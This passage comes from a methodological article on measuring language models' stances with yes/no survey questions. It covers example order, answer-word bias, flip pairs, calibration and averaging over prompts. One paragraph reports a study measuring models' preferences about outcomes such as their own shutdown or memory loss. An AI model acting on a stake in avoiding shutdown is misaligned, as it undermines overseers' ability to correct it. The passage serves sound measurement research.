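If the second answer is "yes" with probability 0.60 after a first answer of "yes" and 0.45 after a first answer of "no", the coupling is 0.41 − (−0.20) = 0.61. The second answer moves towards the first when the coupling is positive and away from it when the coupling is negative.

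To find the cause, Armstrong compared the model's representation of the first answer when it was "yes" with the representation when it was "no". The difference between the two is a direction, meaning a particular pattern of increases and decreases in the numbers. Armstrong averaged these differences over many questions to get one shared direction for each model, then removed the information along that direction by setting it to a constant value in a range of layers. This is called ablation. The table gives the results for six models:

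| Model | Average change in yes-probability | Pairs with positive coupling | Coupling left after ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.71 | 100% | 6% |
| Mistral 7B, base | 0.15 | 93% | 10% |
| Mistral 7B, instruction-tuned | 0.09 | 48% | −3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | 0.17 | 19% | 2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, instruction-tuned | 0.06 | 36% | 10% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | 0.17 | 12% | 3% |

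Ablating the shared direction left at most 17 percent of the coupling in all 22 models. Removing a random direction left 75 to 106 percent in the 19 instruction-tuned models, so the effect depends on this particular direction. But even the gentlest version of the ablation also reversed about 40 percent of Qwen3-1.7B's answers to questions asked on their own. The shared direction evidently carries both the influence of the earlier answer and part of that model's general tendency to say "yes" or "no".

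Only Qwen3-0.6B fits a simple pull towards the last answer, which would make every coupling positive. In Llama 3.1 8B, an earlier "yes" made a later "yes" less likely in about four out of five pairs. The same internal signal can have opposite effects on different later questions. Armstrong measured these effects by adding a fixed-size step along the shared direction and recording the change in the second answer. The study calls this change the read gain. If the step raises the log-odds of "yes" by 0.3 for one later question and lowers them by 0.3 for another, their read gains are +0.3 and −0.3. The same earlier "yes" then pushes the answer to one towards "yes" and the answer to the other towards "no".

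The read gain predicted the coupling in 19 of the 20 models where Armstrong measured it, while the strength of the signal from the first answer hardly helped to predict it. Negative read gains became more common with instruction tuning. In Mistral 7B, the share of questions with a negative read gain rose from zero in the base version to 49 percent in the instruction-tuned version.

The meaning of the questions can explain some negative couplings, since a person who calls chess a sport may be less likely to call it mainly a hobby. But when Armstrong replaced the survey instruction with one for a helpful assistant, the share of pairs with positive coupling in Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 rose from 12 to 81 percent. The questions were the same, so their meaning cannot explain the increase.

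Armstrong tested only one earlier answer, on the same subject as the second question, and did not vary the distance between them. No one yet knows how the effects of sixty answers on different subjects combine. But if they work similarly, moving a "yes" to the end of the list could raise the probability of "yes" for one target question and lower it for another, and a new system prompt could reverse both effects.

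## Telling a change of opinion from a change in the form of the answer

If a new order of examples raises a model's yes-probability on nuclear power from 0.40 to 0.60, the model may now favour nuclear power more. The rise could also come from a stronger tendency to produce the word "yes", to choose the answer that the instruction lists first, or to affirm whatever the question asks. A model's stance is the side of an issue that it favours across equivalent ways of asking, so only greater support for nuclear power would be a change of stance. The other causes would be changes in response form, which covers the features of an answer that carry no opinion.

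A single yes/no question can't separate these causes, because a "yes" supports the proposal, uses a particular word and affirms, all at once. Each cause responds to a different change in the prompt:

| Possible cause of a "yes" | Change to the prompt | Result if this is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Support for nuclear power | Ask whether the country should do without new plants | The answer becomes "no" |
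| The word "yes" | Let "A" stand for yes and "B" for no | The lean disappears |
| The first position | Write "no or yes" instead of "yes or no" | The answer becomes "no" |
| Affirming in general | Ask the opposite question, with letters as answers | The model still affirms |

### The flip pair

Huang combined these changes in the study of moral dilemmas, which ran mostly in July and August 2026. The study ran the ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models at different reasoning settings, for a total of 23 configurations. In each dilemma, one option breaks a moral rule or sacrifices someone for a greater good, and the other follows the rule. The main results exclude two of the twenty dilemmas, both veterinary, because some models refused to answer them.

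A flip pair is two prompts that pose the same decision and differ in one feature of the response. One prompt might ask "Do you approve?" of breaking the rule, and the other "Do you oppose?". Let p₊ be the probability that the model endorses the action when endorsing it takes a "yes", and p₋ the probability when endorsing it takes a "no". Then:

stance: z = p₊ + p₋ − 1

response form: b = p₊ − p₋

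Suppose a model answers "yes" to "Do you approve?" with probability 0.9, and "no" to "Do you oppose?" with probability 0.3. Then z = 0.9 + 0.3 − 1 = 0.2 and b = 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6. Averaged over the two questions, the model endorses the action 60 percent of the time, which is mild support. The first question alone would have given 90 percent. b is large because the model also answers "yes" to the second question 70 percent of the time.

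Both quantities run from −1 to +1, and together they distinguish respondents that a single question would confuse:

| Respondent | "Yes" to approving | "Yes" to opposing | z | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model above | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Firm supporter | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Undecided, no lean to either word | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Always says "no" | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | −1.0 |

The formulas treat approving and opposing as exact opposites. A neutral respondent could honestly answer "no" to both questions, and b would count that as an effect of response form. Huang's main reply is that the models rarely gave neutral answers when they could use their own words.

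### The word, its position and the act of affirming

To separate the word from its position, Huang also reversed the order in which the instruction listed the two answers. If d₁ is the value of b with "yes" first and d₂ its value with "no" first, then:

word = (d₁ + d₂) / 2

position = (d₁ − d₂) / 2

Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had the largest contrast, −0.91 with "yes" listed first, which means it answered "no" about 95 percent of the time, averaged over questions about approving and questions about opposing. A bias towards the word "no" accounts for −0.70 of the contrast, and a bias towards the answer listed last accounts for −0.21. With "no" listed first, the two biases oppose each other and the contrast shrinks to −0.48. The exact size of these figures is uncertain because they come from the 43 percent of planned question blocks in which Huang could read every answer as "yes"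 or "no". When the model could reason first, the contrast shrank to −0.22.

Researchers can measure a model's pull towards affirming by having it answer with letters. Huang told the models to answer "A" for yes or "B" for no, and varied the verb, which letter meant yes, and the order of the letters. Huang averaged the results over all these versions and called any remaining preference for affirming "verdict attachment".

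GPT-5.6-Luna without reasoning had a yes/no contrast of −0.08, statistically indistinguishable from zero, so reversing the question alone would not have revealed a problem. But its verdict attachment was +0.42 when the answers were labelled with letters, which means it affirmed about 71 percent of the time. A respondent who treated approving and opposing as opposites would affirm exactly half the time. Other neutral labels gave similar results, +0.38 with the numbers 1 and 2 and +0.39 with plus and minus signs. A tendency to affirm and a tendency to choose the word "no" could cancel out in a yes/no question, which would explain the near-zero contrast.

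Luna's verdict attachment of +0.42 depends on how Huang reversed the question. The main experiment changed one verb, from "approve" to "oppose". When a supplementary experiment rewrote the whole question around the opposite action, Luna's verdict attachment fell to +0.13, no longer clearly different from zero, and the word part of its yes/no contrast moved from −0.03 to −0.29. The difference between the letter result and the yes/no result therefore hardly changed, from 0.45 to 0.41. Luna affirms more with letters than with "yes" and "no" in both versions, but how much it affirms overall depends on the wording.

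### Answers without "yes" or "no"

Huang also measured stance by having the models rate how acceptable each course of action was, instead of asking a yes/no question. The ratings used scales from 0 to 10 and from 0 to 100, with varied wording and with either end of the scale meaning "acceptable". The stance θ, between −1 and +1, is the average rating of one action minus that of the other, after rescaling. Equivalent versions of the rating question typically gave stances that differed by 0.10 to 0.21, much less than the largest yes/no contrasts. In the median configuration, about 90 percent of the variation between versions came from the form of the question and 10 percent from chance, so repeating one version many times would miss most of it.

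In a third test, the models wrote in their own words what they would do, and a separate model classified each reply. Two such judges, from different companies, both found a clear decision in 97.5 percent of 23,035 replies. They agreed on 99.3 percent of the replies they both scored, so the decisions were easy to classify. The free-text decisions had a median correlation of 0.87 with the ratings across dilemmas, and they correlated equally well with z from the yes/no questions.

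Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning gave very lopsided yes/no answers, but its free-text decisions correlated at 0.84 with its ratings and at 0.70 with z. The model distinguished between the dilemmas, though its answers to a single yes/no question mostly didn't show this.

A correlation between two methods means that they rank the dilemmas similarly. It would stay the same if one method made every action look 0.2 more acceptable, so it is weaker evidence about which side of neutral a model is on. A researcher who uses free text to check an order effect should compare the level of support in both orders, not only the ranking. If reordering the examples changes the yes-probability but not the written decisions, the order has probably affected only the form of the answer.

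### Which way models lean

People tend to agree with survey statements whatever the statements say, a tendency called acquiescence bias. Braun cites an estimate that the effect is about 10 percent. One explanation is that respondents avoid contradicting the apparent authority behind a questionnaire. An acquiescent respondent might agree both that the state should redistribute income and that it should leave incomes alone, which would give a positive b.

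Braun looked for the same bias in five models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, using tasks based on legal texts. Each model first chose between two options, such as "valid" and "void" for a contract clause, and then answered yes/no versions of the same question. In English, the models rejected the first option more often when asked a plain yes/no question, by 31 to 203 percent depending on the model. Braun concluded that models lean towards "no" whether it means agreement or disagreement. The German and Polish results had no clear pattern.

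The published counts don't support the part of this conclusion that concerns agreement. When the question is "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?", a "no" accepts that the clause is valid. Braun compared the number of these "no" answers with the number of times the model had originally rejected the first option, but it should be compared with the number of times the model had accepted that option. All five models answered "no" less often than they had accepted the first option. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, chose the first option for 2,915 of 3,394 English items but answered "no" to the "disagree" question only 1,390 times.

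Treating the "agree" and "disagree" questions as a flip pair avoids the problem. A consistent respondent would say "yes" to exactly one question in each pair, or 50 percent overall. Braun's English counts give these percentages:

| Model | "Yes" to "Do you agree?" | "Yes" to "Do you disagree?" | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67 | 59 | 63 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 42 | 78 | 60 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 75 | 53 | 64 |
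| Llama 3.3 70B | 38 | 92 | 65 |
| GPT-4o | 42 | 57 | 49 |

Four of the five models leaned towards "yes" on this pair, and GPT-4o hardly leaned at all. This isn't clear evidence of acquiescence either, because the models could have been favouring the first option, and the instruction always listed "Yes" before "No". A tendency to reject the statement would fit the rest of the English results, since rejections became more common in every yes/no version, whether rejecting the statement meant answering "no" or "yes".

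Newer evidence suggests that the direction of the bias depends on the model. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (Hasan, Greff and Grissom, 2026) tested 29 models on short logic questions, such as whether someone who will "probably" attend a party "might" attend it. The paper defines bias as accuracy on questions where the correct answer is "yes" minus accuracy on questions where it is "no", so a model that always says "yes" scores +1 and one that always says "no" scores −1. Fifteen models leaned towards "yes" and fourteen towards "no", with scores ranging from +0.84 for Qwen3 0.6B to −0.66 for the smallest Gemma 4 model. The direction also differed within the Qwen3 family, where the 14B model scored −0.39.

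The lean also depends on the questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored +0.10 on these logic questions, a slight lean towards "yes", but had a contrast of −0.27 on Huang's moral dilemmas when it answered without reasoning. A bias measured on factual or logical questions may therefore be a poor predictor of how the same model answers political ones.

### Stable answers that report no opinion

A model that always answers "no", as OLMo nearly always did on the Swiss questionnaire, has an order sensitivity of zero. This label bias can be mistaken for robustness, even though the answers contain no information about the model's stance.

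Stability across question forms can be a misleading measure of a model, since on the logic questions it would rank Qwen3 1.7B above Gemma 4 31B, the most accurate model. Hasan and colleagues asked these questions in five forms, such as "Is it true that...?" and "Does it follow that...?". Qwen's accuracy varied by only 2 percentage points across the forms, but it was right on just 21 percent of the questions whose correct answer was "no". Gemma's accuracy varied by 50 points, largely because of its errors on "Does it not follow that...?".

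For this reason the researchers scored each model by its accuracy on "yes" questions or on "no" questions, whichever was lower. A constant answer scores 0 and random guessing about 0.5. Only 9 of the 29 models scored above 0.5. This score can't be calculated for an opinion survey, which has no correct answers, but a flip pair can similarly detect a constant answer, because a constant "no" gives z = 0 and b = −1.

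A firm opinion also produces stable answers. If a model's yes-probability is already 0.99, another push towards "yes" can hardly raise it. This is saturation, and it can hide a strong influence of the response form. Huang separates the two with a fitted curve:

p₊ = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ + m)/s))

p₋ = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − m)/s))

Here θ is the stance from the graded ratings. Susceptibility, m, is how far the response form shifts the model, measured on the same scale as θ. Decisiveness, s, is how gradually the answer changes from "no" to "yes" as the stance changes, so a small s means an abrupt switch. With m fixed at 0.2, the formulas give:

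| θ | s | p₊ | p₋ | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 0.20 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.46 |
| 0.3 | 0.20 | 0.92 | 0.62 | 0.30 |
| 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.04 |
| 0.3 | 0.03 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.03 |

The susceptibility is the same in every row, but b falls from 0.46 to 0.03 as the model becomes more opinionated or more decisive. A small effect is therefore little evidence of low susceptibility unless the model could answer some of the questions either way.

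Three of Huang's configurations had near-zero contrasts for different reasons. GPT-5.4-mini without reasoning was close to its tipping point on 17 of 18 dilemmas, so any effect of the word should have been visible, but its fitted m was only −0.03. Gemini 3 Flash was close to its tipping point on three, and the fit suggests that pulls towards "no" and towards the first position partly cancelled. Claude Opus 5 with maximum reasoning had an s of 0.03 and was so decisive that its susceptibility was hard to estimate.

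Huang checked the fit by predicting how Claude Haiku 4.5 would answer ten new dilemmas. The average word effect was −0.49 (predicted −0.44), and the position effect was −0.32 (predicted −0.37). Predictions for individual dilemmas were poor, with correlations of 0.20 and 0.39, and reusing the old average would have predicted the position effect better. The curve describes averages reasonably well but isn't accurate enough to correct the answer to a single question.

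Saturation can hide order effects in the same way, so tests of example order should report log-odds as well as yes-probabilities.

### Reversing the examples without changing the politics

None of Huang's reported comparisons tests the effect of in-context examples, but the reasoning behind the flip pair applies to them too. A run of "no" answers may make the word "no" more likely, or it may suggest a person with particular politics, whose views the model then follows in its own answer. With the usual wording, both explanations often predict the same answer.

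Reverse-worded examples could separate them. The design that follows is a proposal, and its numbers are invented. Start with a respondent who opposes two left-wing policies:

> Should the country introduce a minimum wage? no
>
> Should parental leave become longer? no
>
> Should the state redistribute income?

Then rewrite the examples so that the same opinions require the opposite word:

> Should the country do without a minimum wage? yes
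>
> Should parental leave stay as it is or become shorter? yes
>
> Should the state redistribute income?

A model that responds only to the politics of the examples should be equally likely to answer yes to the target question in both prompts. If it copies the answer word from the examples, it will be more likely to answer yes in the second.

If we also reverse the target question, to "Should the state refrain from redistributing income?", we have four prompts. Suppose the log-odds of "yes" are the sum of three influences. The model's general lean towards "no" contributes −0.2. The respondent's politics contribute −1.0 on the original target and +1.0 on the reversed one. Copying the examples' answers contributes −0.8 when those answers are "no" and +0.8 when they are "yes".

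| Examples | Target question | Log-odds of "yes" | Yes-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, answered "no" | Original | −2.0 | 0.12 |
| Original, answered "no" | Reversed | 0.0 | 0.50 |
| Reversed, answered "yes" | Original | −0.4 | 0.40 |
| Reversed, answered "yes" | Reversed | +1.6 | 0.83 |

The four results are enough to calculate all three influences. The general lean is the average of the four log-odds, −0.2. The effect of copying is half the difference between the average after "yes" examples (0.6) and the average after "no" examples (−1.0), which is 0.8. The stance is half the difference between the average for the original target (−1.2) and the average for the reversed target (0.8), which is −1.0. Without the lean and the copying, the yes-probability on redistribution would be 0.27. A researcher who ran only the first prompt would report 0.12 and overstate the model's opposition.

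The stance in this calculation still combines the respondent's politics with the model's own leaning. Repeating the test with a left-wing respondent would show how much of the stance depends on the examples.

The same method can test recency bias. Switching the last example's answer from "yes" to "no" changes both the final word and the opinion it expresses. Reversing the question's wording as well changes the word but keeps the opinion. If the probability of "yes" then falls, the model is copying the most recent answer. If it barely moves, any effect of the last example comes from its topic or political leaning.

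For a long questionnaire, a researcher could reverse the meaning of a random half of the example questions in each prompt and flip their answers to match. Respondents who originally answered "yes" to 40 of 60 questions and those who answered "yes" to 20 would then all have about 30 "yes" answers, so the number of "yes" answers would no longer indicate a respondent's politics. This would test whether the base Llama models did so badly on some Swiss questions because they favored whichever word, "yes" or "no", appeared more often in the examples. If they did, their predictions on those questions should no longer lean toward the wrong answer.

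The reversed questions need careful wording. Someone who likes the current minimum wage would say "no" both to raising it and to lowering it, so the two questions are not opposites. Adding "not" is also risky, because "Is it not correct that...?" can sound like an invitation to agree. When Hasan and colleagues replaced "incorrect" and "invalid" with "not correct" and "not valid", the share of "yes" answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from 24 to 85 percent, although the logical content was the same. Luna's results also changed with the way Huang reversed the question, so each example should have at least two reversed versions, and the estimated stance should be similar across them.

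## Correcting for the examples and averaging over them

Reversed questions can separate a preference for the word "yes" from support for a proposal, but someone has to write them and check that they are opposites. A researcher can instead keep the original questions and either estimate how far a prompt pushes the model towards one word and subtract that push, or average the results over many different example lists.

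### Subtracting the answer to an empty question

Contextual calibration estimates the push by giving the model nothing to judge. Zhao and colleagues introduced it in 2021, in the same paper that named recency bias. It has four steps:

1. Keep the instruction and the examples, but replace the target question with an empty input such as "N/A".
2. Read the probabilities of "yes" and "no".
3. Put the real target question back and read the probabilities again.
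4. Divide each probability from step 3 by the probability of the same word from step 2, and rescale the results so that they sum to one.

In one of the film-review prompts, GPT-3 rated "N/A" as 61.8 percent positive. Suppose a yes/no prompt gives the same split, 0.618 for "yes" and 0.382 for "no", and the real question gets 0.60 and 0.40:

yes: 0.60 / 0.618 = 0.971

no: 0.40 / 0.382 = 1.047

corrected yes-probability = 0.971 / (0.971 + 1.047) ≈ 0.48

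The correction changes the answer from "yes" to "no" because the real question made "yes" slightly less likely than an empty one did. In log-odds, subtracting the empty question's 0.481 from the real question's 0.405 gives −0.076.

The published formula rescales differently in step 4, using a softmax, which exponentiates the two quotients first. This never changes which word has the higher probability, so it doesn't affect classification, but it does distort the yes-probability. For example, if the empty input gives the two words equal probability, no correction is needed, but the softmax would still change a yes-probability of 0.90 to 0.83.

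To remove order effects, the researcher has to repeat the correction for every order of the examples. Suppose another order gives 0.48 for the real question and 0.50 for "N/A". The corrected value is 0.48, the same as in the first order. This works only if reordering shifts the log-odds of both inputs equally. Armstrong found that the same earlier "yes" can raise the log-odds for one later question and lower them for another, and no single subtraction can cancel both effects.

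With four examples in the prompt, calibration raised the average accuracy of the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 on film reviews from 59.1 to 79.9 percent. The standard deviation across example sets fell only from 10.2 to 7.8 points.

### An even split as the zero point

Zhao and colleagues compare calibration to zeroing a scale. An empty scale should read zero because nothing is on it, but there is no similar reason for a model to give "yes" a probability of 0.50 when the opinion question is empty. "No" could be a sensible answer to an unspecified proposal, since few people would endorse a policy before hearing what it is. With film reviews, researchers can check whether calibration improves accuracy. Opinion questions have no answer key, so no comparable test can show that 0.50 is the right baseline.

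The problem is worse when the examples describe a person. If a politician said "yes" to 45 of 60 questions, 0.75 is a good estimate of the probability of "yes" on an unknown question, and it reflects the politician's record. Suppose the model gives 0.75 for "N/A" and 0.70 for the real question. Calibration lowers the 0.70 to 0.44, which predicts "no" for someone who usually says "yes".

The choice of empty input also affects the result. In a film-review test, accuracy was 66.5 percent without calibration, and calibration raised it to between 69.1 percent with the empty input "the" and 79.4 percent with "the man." In the worked example, if the model gave "yes" a probability of 0.55 on the empty input instead of 0.618, the corrected probability would be 0.55 and the answer would be "yes" again. An opinion researcher has no accuracy figures to help choose among empty inputs.

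The best reply is that the correction removes a preference for the word "yes" and should leave the model's stance on the issue unchanged. The input "N/A" mentions no policy, so a lean towards "yes" on that input can't be support for one. This holds if the lean reflects only the preference for the word, and if that preference is equally strong on the real question.

A flip pair can test the second condition without an answer key, because the yes-probabilities of a question and its exact opposite should sum to one. Suppose the question gets 0.60 and its opposite 0.64. Calibration with the "N/A" figures changes these to 0.48 and 0.52, which sum to one. But if the opposite had got 0.40, the pair would already have summed to one, and calibration would have changed it to 0.48 and 0.29, which sum to 0.77. The test can reveal a wrong correction for the word "yes", but it can't show that a model with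 no opinion on the issue would score 0.50.

### Other reference points

Later methods replace the empty input with something closer to a real question. *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning* (2026) describes several of these methods as subtracting a reference value from the log-odds and differing only in where that value comes from.

| Reference value | What it treats as neutral in an opinion survey |
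|---|---|
| Answer to an empty input | No question at all |
| Answer to random words from the task's texts | A jumble of political words |
| Zero-shot answer to the same question | The model's own answer without examples |
| Average answer over a batch of questions | The model's average answer to the questionnaire |

The third option measures the effect of the examples and removes no lean that the model has without them.

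To compare such corrections, researchers need a measure of label bias. Reif and Schwartz (2024), in *Beyond Performance*, used two. The first, BiasScore, is the distance between a model's average answer probabilities and an even split, with equal weight given to questions with each correct answer. With two answers, an average yes-probability of 0.55 scores 0.05. This differs from the bias score in the Swiss study, which uses human respondents as its reference point. The second measure is the standard deviation of the model's accuracy across the correct answers, divided by the mean. A model that is right on 90 percent of "yes" questions and 50 percent of "no" questions scores 0.2 / 0.7 ≈ 0.29. The two can give different impressions of the same model, because one that gives "yes" a probability of 0.55 on every question has a small average lean but never answers "no". Haller and colleagues noted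 in 2025 that nobody had systematically assessed label bias in political tests. One reason may be that both measures need questions with correct answers.

Across 279 tasks and ten models from 2023, Reif and Schwartz found that contextual calibration brought little gain and made label bias substantially worse in instruction-tuned models. They suspect that strings like "N/A" are too unlike the inputs these models saw in training. Their alternative, leave-one-out calibration, removes one example from the list, asks the model that example's question, and repeats this for every example. It then averages the probabilities separately for examples labelled "yes" and "no", and takes the midpoint between the two averages as the reference. With eight or sixteen examples, this method had higher accuracy and less bias than the other two calibration methods they tested.

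Leave-one-out calibration would suit the Swiss prompts, though nobody seems to have tried it there. The politician's real answers could serve as the labels, so the method would correct the model's predictions of that politician's answers. It wouldn't provide a neutral point for measuring the model's own stance.

### Token-level correction on yes/no questions

In 2025, Bhatt and Ivanova compared two corrections on sixteen open models, using yes/no questions about general knowledge and short scenarios. The first subtracts the log-probabilities that "yes" and "no" have at the start of a text, before any question or examples. The second measures the average bias on four fifths of the questions and subtracts it from the answers to the remaining fifth. The table shows the change in average bias. A change of −100 percent means the bias disappeared, and a larger decrease means it reversed.

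| Questions and prompt | No-context correction | Dataset correction |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge, zero-shot | −151% | −102% |
| General knowledge, few-shot | −56% | −93% |
| Short scenarios, zero-shot | −136% | −91% |
| Short scenarios, few-shot | −208% | −106% |

The no-context correction was unreliable. In the last row, it reversed the bias and made it slightly larger. The dataset correction worked well because the correct answers were evenly split between yes and no, so any average lean toward one answer had to be an error.

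In an opinion survey, the same subtraction could remove the opinion being measured. Suppose a questionnaire contains ten left-wing proposals, and a left-leaning model answers them with average log-odds of +0.8. Subtracting 0.8 makes the model look neutral. If the questionnaire also asks the exact opposite of every question, a consistent respondent says "yes" to half of all the questions whatever their politics, so the average is a valid reference point.

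Estimating the lean on factual questions and subtracting it from the answers to political ones is risky. In *RBCorr*, Bhatt and Ivanova tested whether a correction estimated in one setting works in another. They counted a transfer as successful if it kept at least 80 percent of both the bias reduction and the accuracy gain. Only 22 percent of transfers between datasets succeeded, and 10 percent of those between models or between prompt formats.

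Contextual calibration did better in *RBCorr* than in the older tests. It reduced the bias of the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on all four yes/no datasets, although accuracy rose by at most 3.2 points. It increased the bias of both the base and instruction-tuned versions on four-choice exam questions. Hasan and colleagues report the lean instead of removing it. An opinion study can do the same by publishing the yes-probability before and after correction, along with its value for the empty input.

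### Averaging over orders, sets and wordings

To average over the examples, the researcher draws several sets of them, puts each set in several random orders, asks the target question in several wordings, and averages the results. The average estimates what a typical prompt of this kind would produce, and calculating it requires no neutral reference point.

How precise it is depends on where the variation comes from. *Meta-learning via Language Model In-context Tuning* (2021) splits the variance, which is the square of the standard deviation, into three terms:

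variance for one random prompt = V(wording) + V(set) + V(order)

V(order) is the variance across orders of the same set of examples, averaged over sets and wordings. V(set) is the variance between sets after averaging over their orders, and V(wording) is the variance between wordings after averaging over sets and orders. The paper applies the formula to accuracy, but it works equally well for the probability of a yes answer.

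Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, divides each term by the number of versions averaged over. With W wordings, S sets and K orders of each set, and the same ordered lists used for every wording, this gives:

variance of the average = V(wording) / W + V(set) / S + V(order) / (S × K)

This short version leaves out interactions, such as when a set of examples affects the answers only under one wording. It also leaves out the random variation in sampled replies. Messing's full formula includes terms for both.

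Suppose the standard deviations are 0.06 for wording, 0.10 for set and 0.08 for order. The variances are then 0.0036, 0.0100 and 0.0064. The last column is the square root of the variance of the average:

| Wordings | Sets | Orders per set | Prompts | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.141 |
| 1 | 1 | 100 | 100 | 0.117 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 100 | 0.068 |
| 1 | 100 | 1 | 100 | 0.061 |
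| 5 | 20 | 1 | 100 | 0.039 |

Averaging over a hundred permutations of one set of examples nearly eliminates the order term, but the standard error falls only from 0.141 to 0.117. More permutations would barely lower it further, because the set term is still 0.0100 and the wording term 0.0036. Spreading a hundred prompts over twenty sets and five wordings instead lowers the standard error to 0.039. Each new set also comes in a new order, so adding sets reduces both the set term and the order term.

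In the invented figures, the choice of examples matters more than their order, but real proportions vary. Li and colleagues measured nearly equal effects for the two, while the older GPT-2 models in the 2021 paper were about twice as sensitive to the choice of examples as to their order. Messing recommends a small pilot study to find out where the variation lies before spending the rest of the budget. Schoch and Ji found that whether one example works better than none depends heavily on which example is used.

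Asking more target questions does not replace averaging over prompts. If 500 questions follow the same example list, any shift that the choice of list causes in all of them stays in the average, while the usual confidence interval gets narrower. In Messing's safety and ideology applications, standard errors that ignored such choices were 53 to 70 percent too small. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) makes the same point about measurements inside models. The models' ranking changed with the prompt, which researchers can correct by adding prompts but not by adding test items.

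The example sets also need a clear definition. If each set contains a different respondent's real answers, V(set) includes differences between people, and the average depends on which respondents are in the sample.

### What averaging leaves behind

Averaging over prompts removes only the effects that vary between them. Suppose a model has no stance on an issue, but the word "yes" gets an extra 0.5 in log-odds in every prompt. The average yes-probability will settle near 0.62, no matter how many example sets and orders the researcher tries. The standard error can become tiny while this bias remains, so even a large averaged study needs a flip pair or a defensible correction for the bias toward "yes".

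A shared question format can cause the same problem. Hung (2026), in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, asked eight models about fifteen outcomes, such as shutdown or loss of memory, in five formats, including a forced choice between two outcomes and a request for an exchange rate. Three models gave too few usable answers for the main analysis. Among the other five, 87.6 percent of the variance that distinguished the models' preferences depended on the format, and 12.4 percent held across formats.

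Hung also calculated a coefficient, with a maximum of 1, for how well a model's ranking of the outcomes would carry over to other formats. It was 0.348 with the five formats, and reaching 0.80 would take about 38 formats. These formats differ from one another far more than two orders of the same examples do, so the figures don't show how many permutations a yes/no study needs. But a study that uses only one format can't show how its results would vary across formats, even if it averages over a thousand example lists.

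### Training a model to ignore the order

Developers can also reduce a model's order sensitivity through training. *Meta-learning via Language Model In-context Tuning* trained small models on many tasks with randomly chosen examples, which cut the models' order sensitivity by 68 percent on one collection of tasks and 83 percent on another. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *PEARL*, used adversarial training, in which one network searches for the example orders that most reduce the language model's performance, and the language model learns to perform well despite them.

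Training on reordered prompts can make a model's answers more stable but less accurate. *Towards Order Fairness* (Chu, Wang and colleagues, May 2026) compared ordinary training with training on eight reordered copies of every prompt, using three models and five datasets. It measured consistency as the share of the eight orders that produced the most common answer. The reordered copies raised consistency in 12 of the 15 combinations of model and dataset but lowered accuracy in 14. On a set of Chinese mathematics problems, the consistency of Llama 3.2 3B rose from 70.5 to 77.1 percent while its accuracy fell from 15.1 to 10.0 percent, because it gave the same wrong answer more often.

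Some of the loss may instead be due to overfitting in the smaller models, because the reordered training set contained eight times as many prompts built from the same 2,000 questions. Chu and colleagues' own method uses reinforcement learning to reward both correct and stable answers. It improved accuracy in all 15 combinations and consistency in 14, though many of the gains were below one point. Asking the model to ignore the order of the text made almost no difference.

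An opinion researcher can't use that reward because it depends on knowing the correct answer. Rewarding only agreement between orders would give the maximum reward to a model that always says "no". *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) avoids a similar problem on tasks with answer keys by identifying the questions a model gets wrong under every prompt. Those questions have zero variance, which makes the model look more stable than it is. Training also changes the model's parameters, so a survey of the trained model may not describe the original one.

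### Searching for the best order

Order search looks for the order of examples that works best, without changing the model. *PLR* (Batorski and Swoboda, 2026) defines the best order as the one with the highest score, such as accuracy, on an evaluation dataset. The method gives each example a number that sets how likely it is to come early. It samples many orders, keeps the best-scoring ones, adjusts the numbers to make similar orders more likely, and repeats.

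Simple random search can work well too. Li and colleagues tried up to 128 random orders on a development set, which is a separate set of questions with known answers. For classification, 16 to 32 orders were enough to reach over 98 percent of the accuracy of the best order chosen using the test answers. But the best order for one set of mathematics problems was no better than average on another. *Active Example Selection for In-Context Learning* (2022) had already warned that reordering alone does not eliminate instability.

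Without correct answers, "best" has nothing to refer to, and choosing between two orders that give different yes-probabilities means choosing the result.

Some search methods do not need correct answers because they favour orders that give uncertain or evenly spread predictions. In a political survey, such a method would select the orders that make the model look most neutral, so the neutrality in the results would partly reflect the selection. Calibrating to an even split has the same flaw, but it is harder to notice here because no correction appears in the results.

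An order can be called best when the goal is to predict people's answers, because the predictions can be checked against their real answers. *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) found that model-generated survey results were consistently biased, but that correcting them with a small set of human responses cut the bias to below 5 percent. A researcher could similarly choose an order for the Swiss prompts by testing orders on some politicians and using the best one for the others. That order would be the best for predicting Swiss politicians' answers, but this wouldn't show whether it brings out the model's own views.

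### Asking each question in a fresh context

The most direct way to avoid order effects is to ask each question in a new conversation with no examples, so that there is nothing to reorder and the answer to one question can't affect the next.

Asking each question in a fresh context without examples removes the variation that examples cause, but base models then often stop answering "yes" or "no", and answers can depend more on the wording, as they usually did in the Swiss study. Label bias, the model's lean towards one answer word, also tends to be larger. Reif and Schwartz measured an average distance from an even split of up to 0.25 without examples and about 0.05 in the best setting with them. In Bhatt and Ivanova's 2025 test, few-shot prompts reduced yes/no bias in three of the four model families.

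Asking each question in a separate call also costs more, because a sixty-item questionnaire needs sixty calls instead of one. This method measures how a model answers a question with no earlier conversation, which may differ from how it answers after a long political discussion.

A compromise is to give each target question its own conversation but keep the examples, as Haller and colleagues did. The model's earlier answers then can't influence later ones, and the examples still make the answer format clear. The example list still affects every answer, so the researcher has to vary the list and average the results.

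## What a yes/no opinion score can show

A researcher who averages over hundreds of example lists can get a precise number and still be wrong about what it measures.

### Reliability and validity

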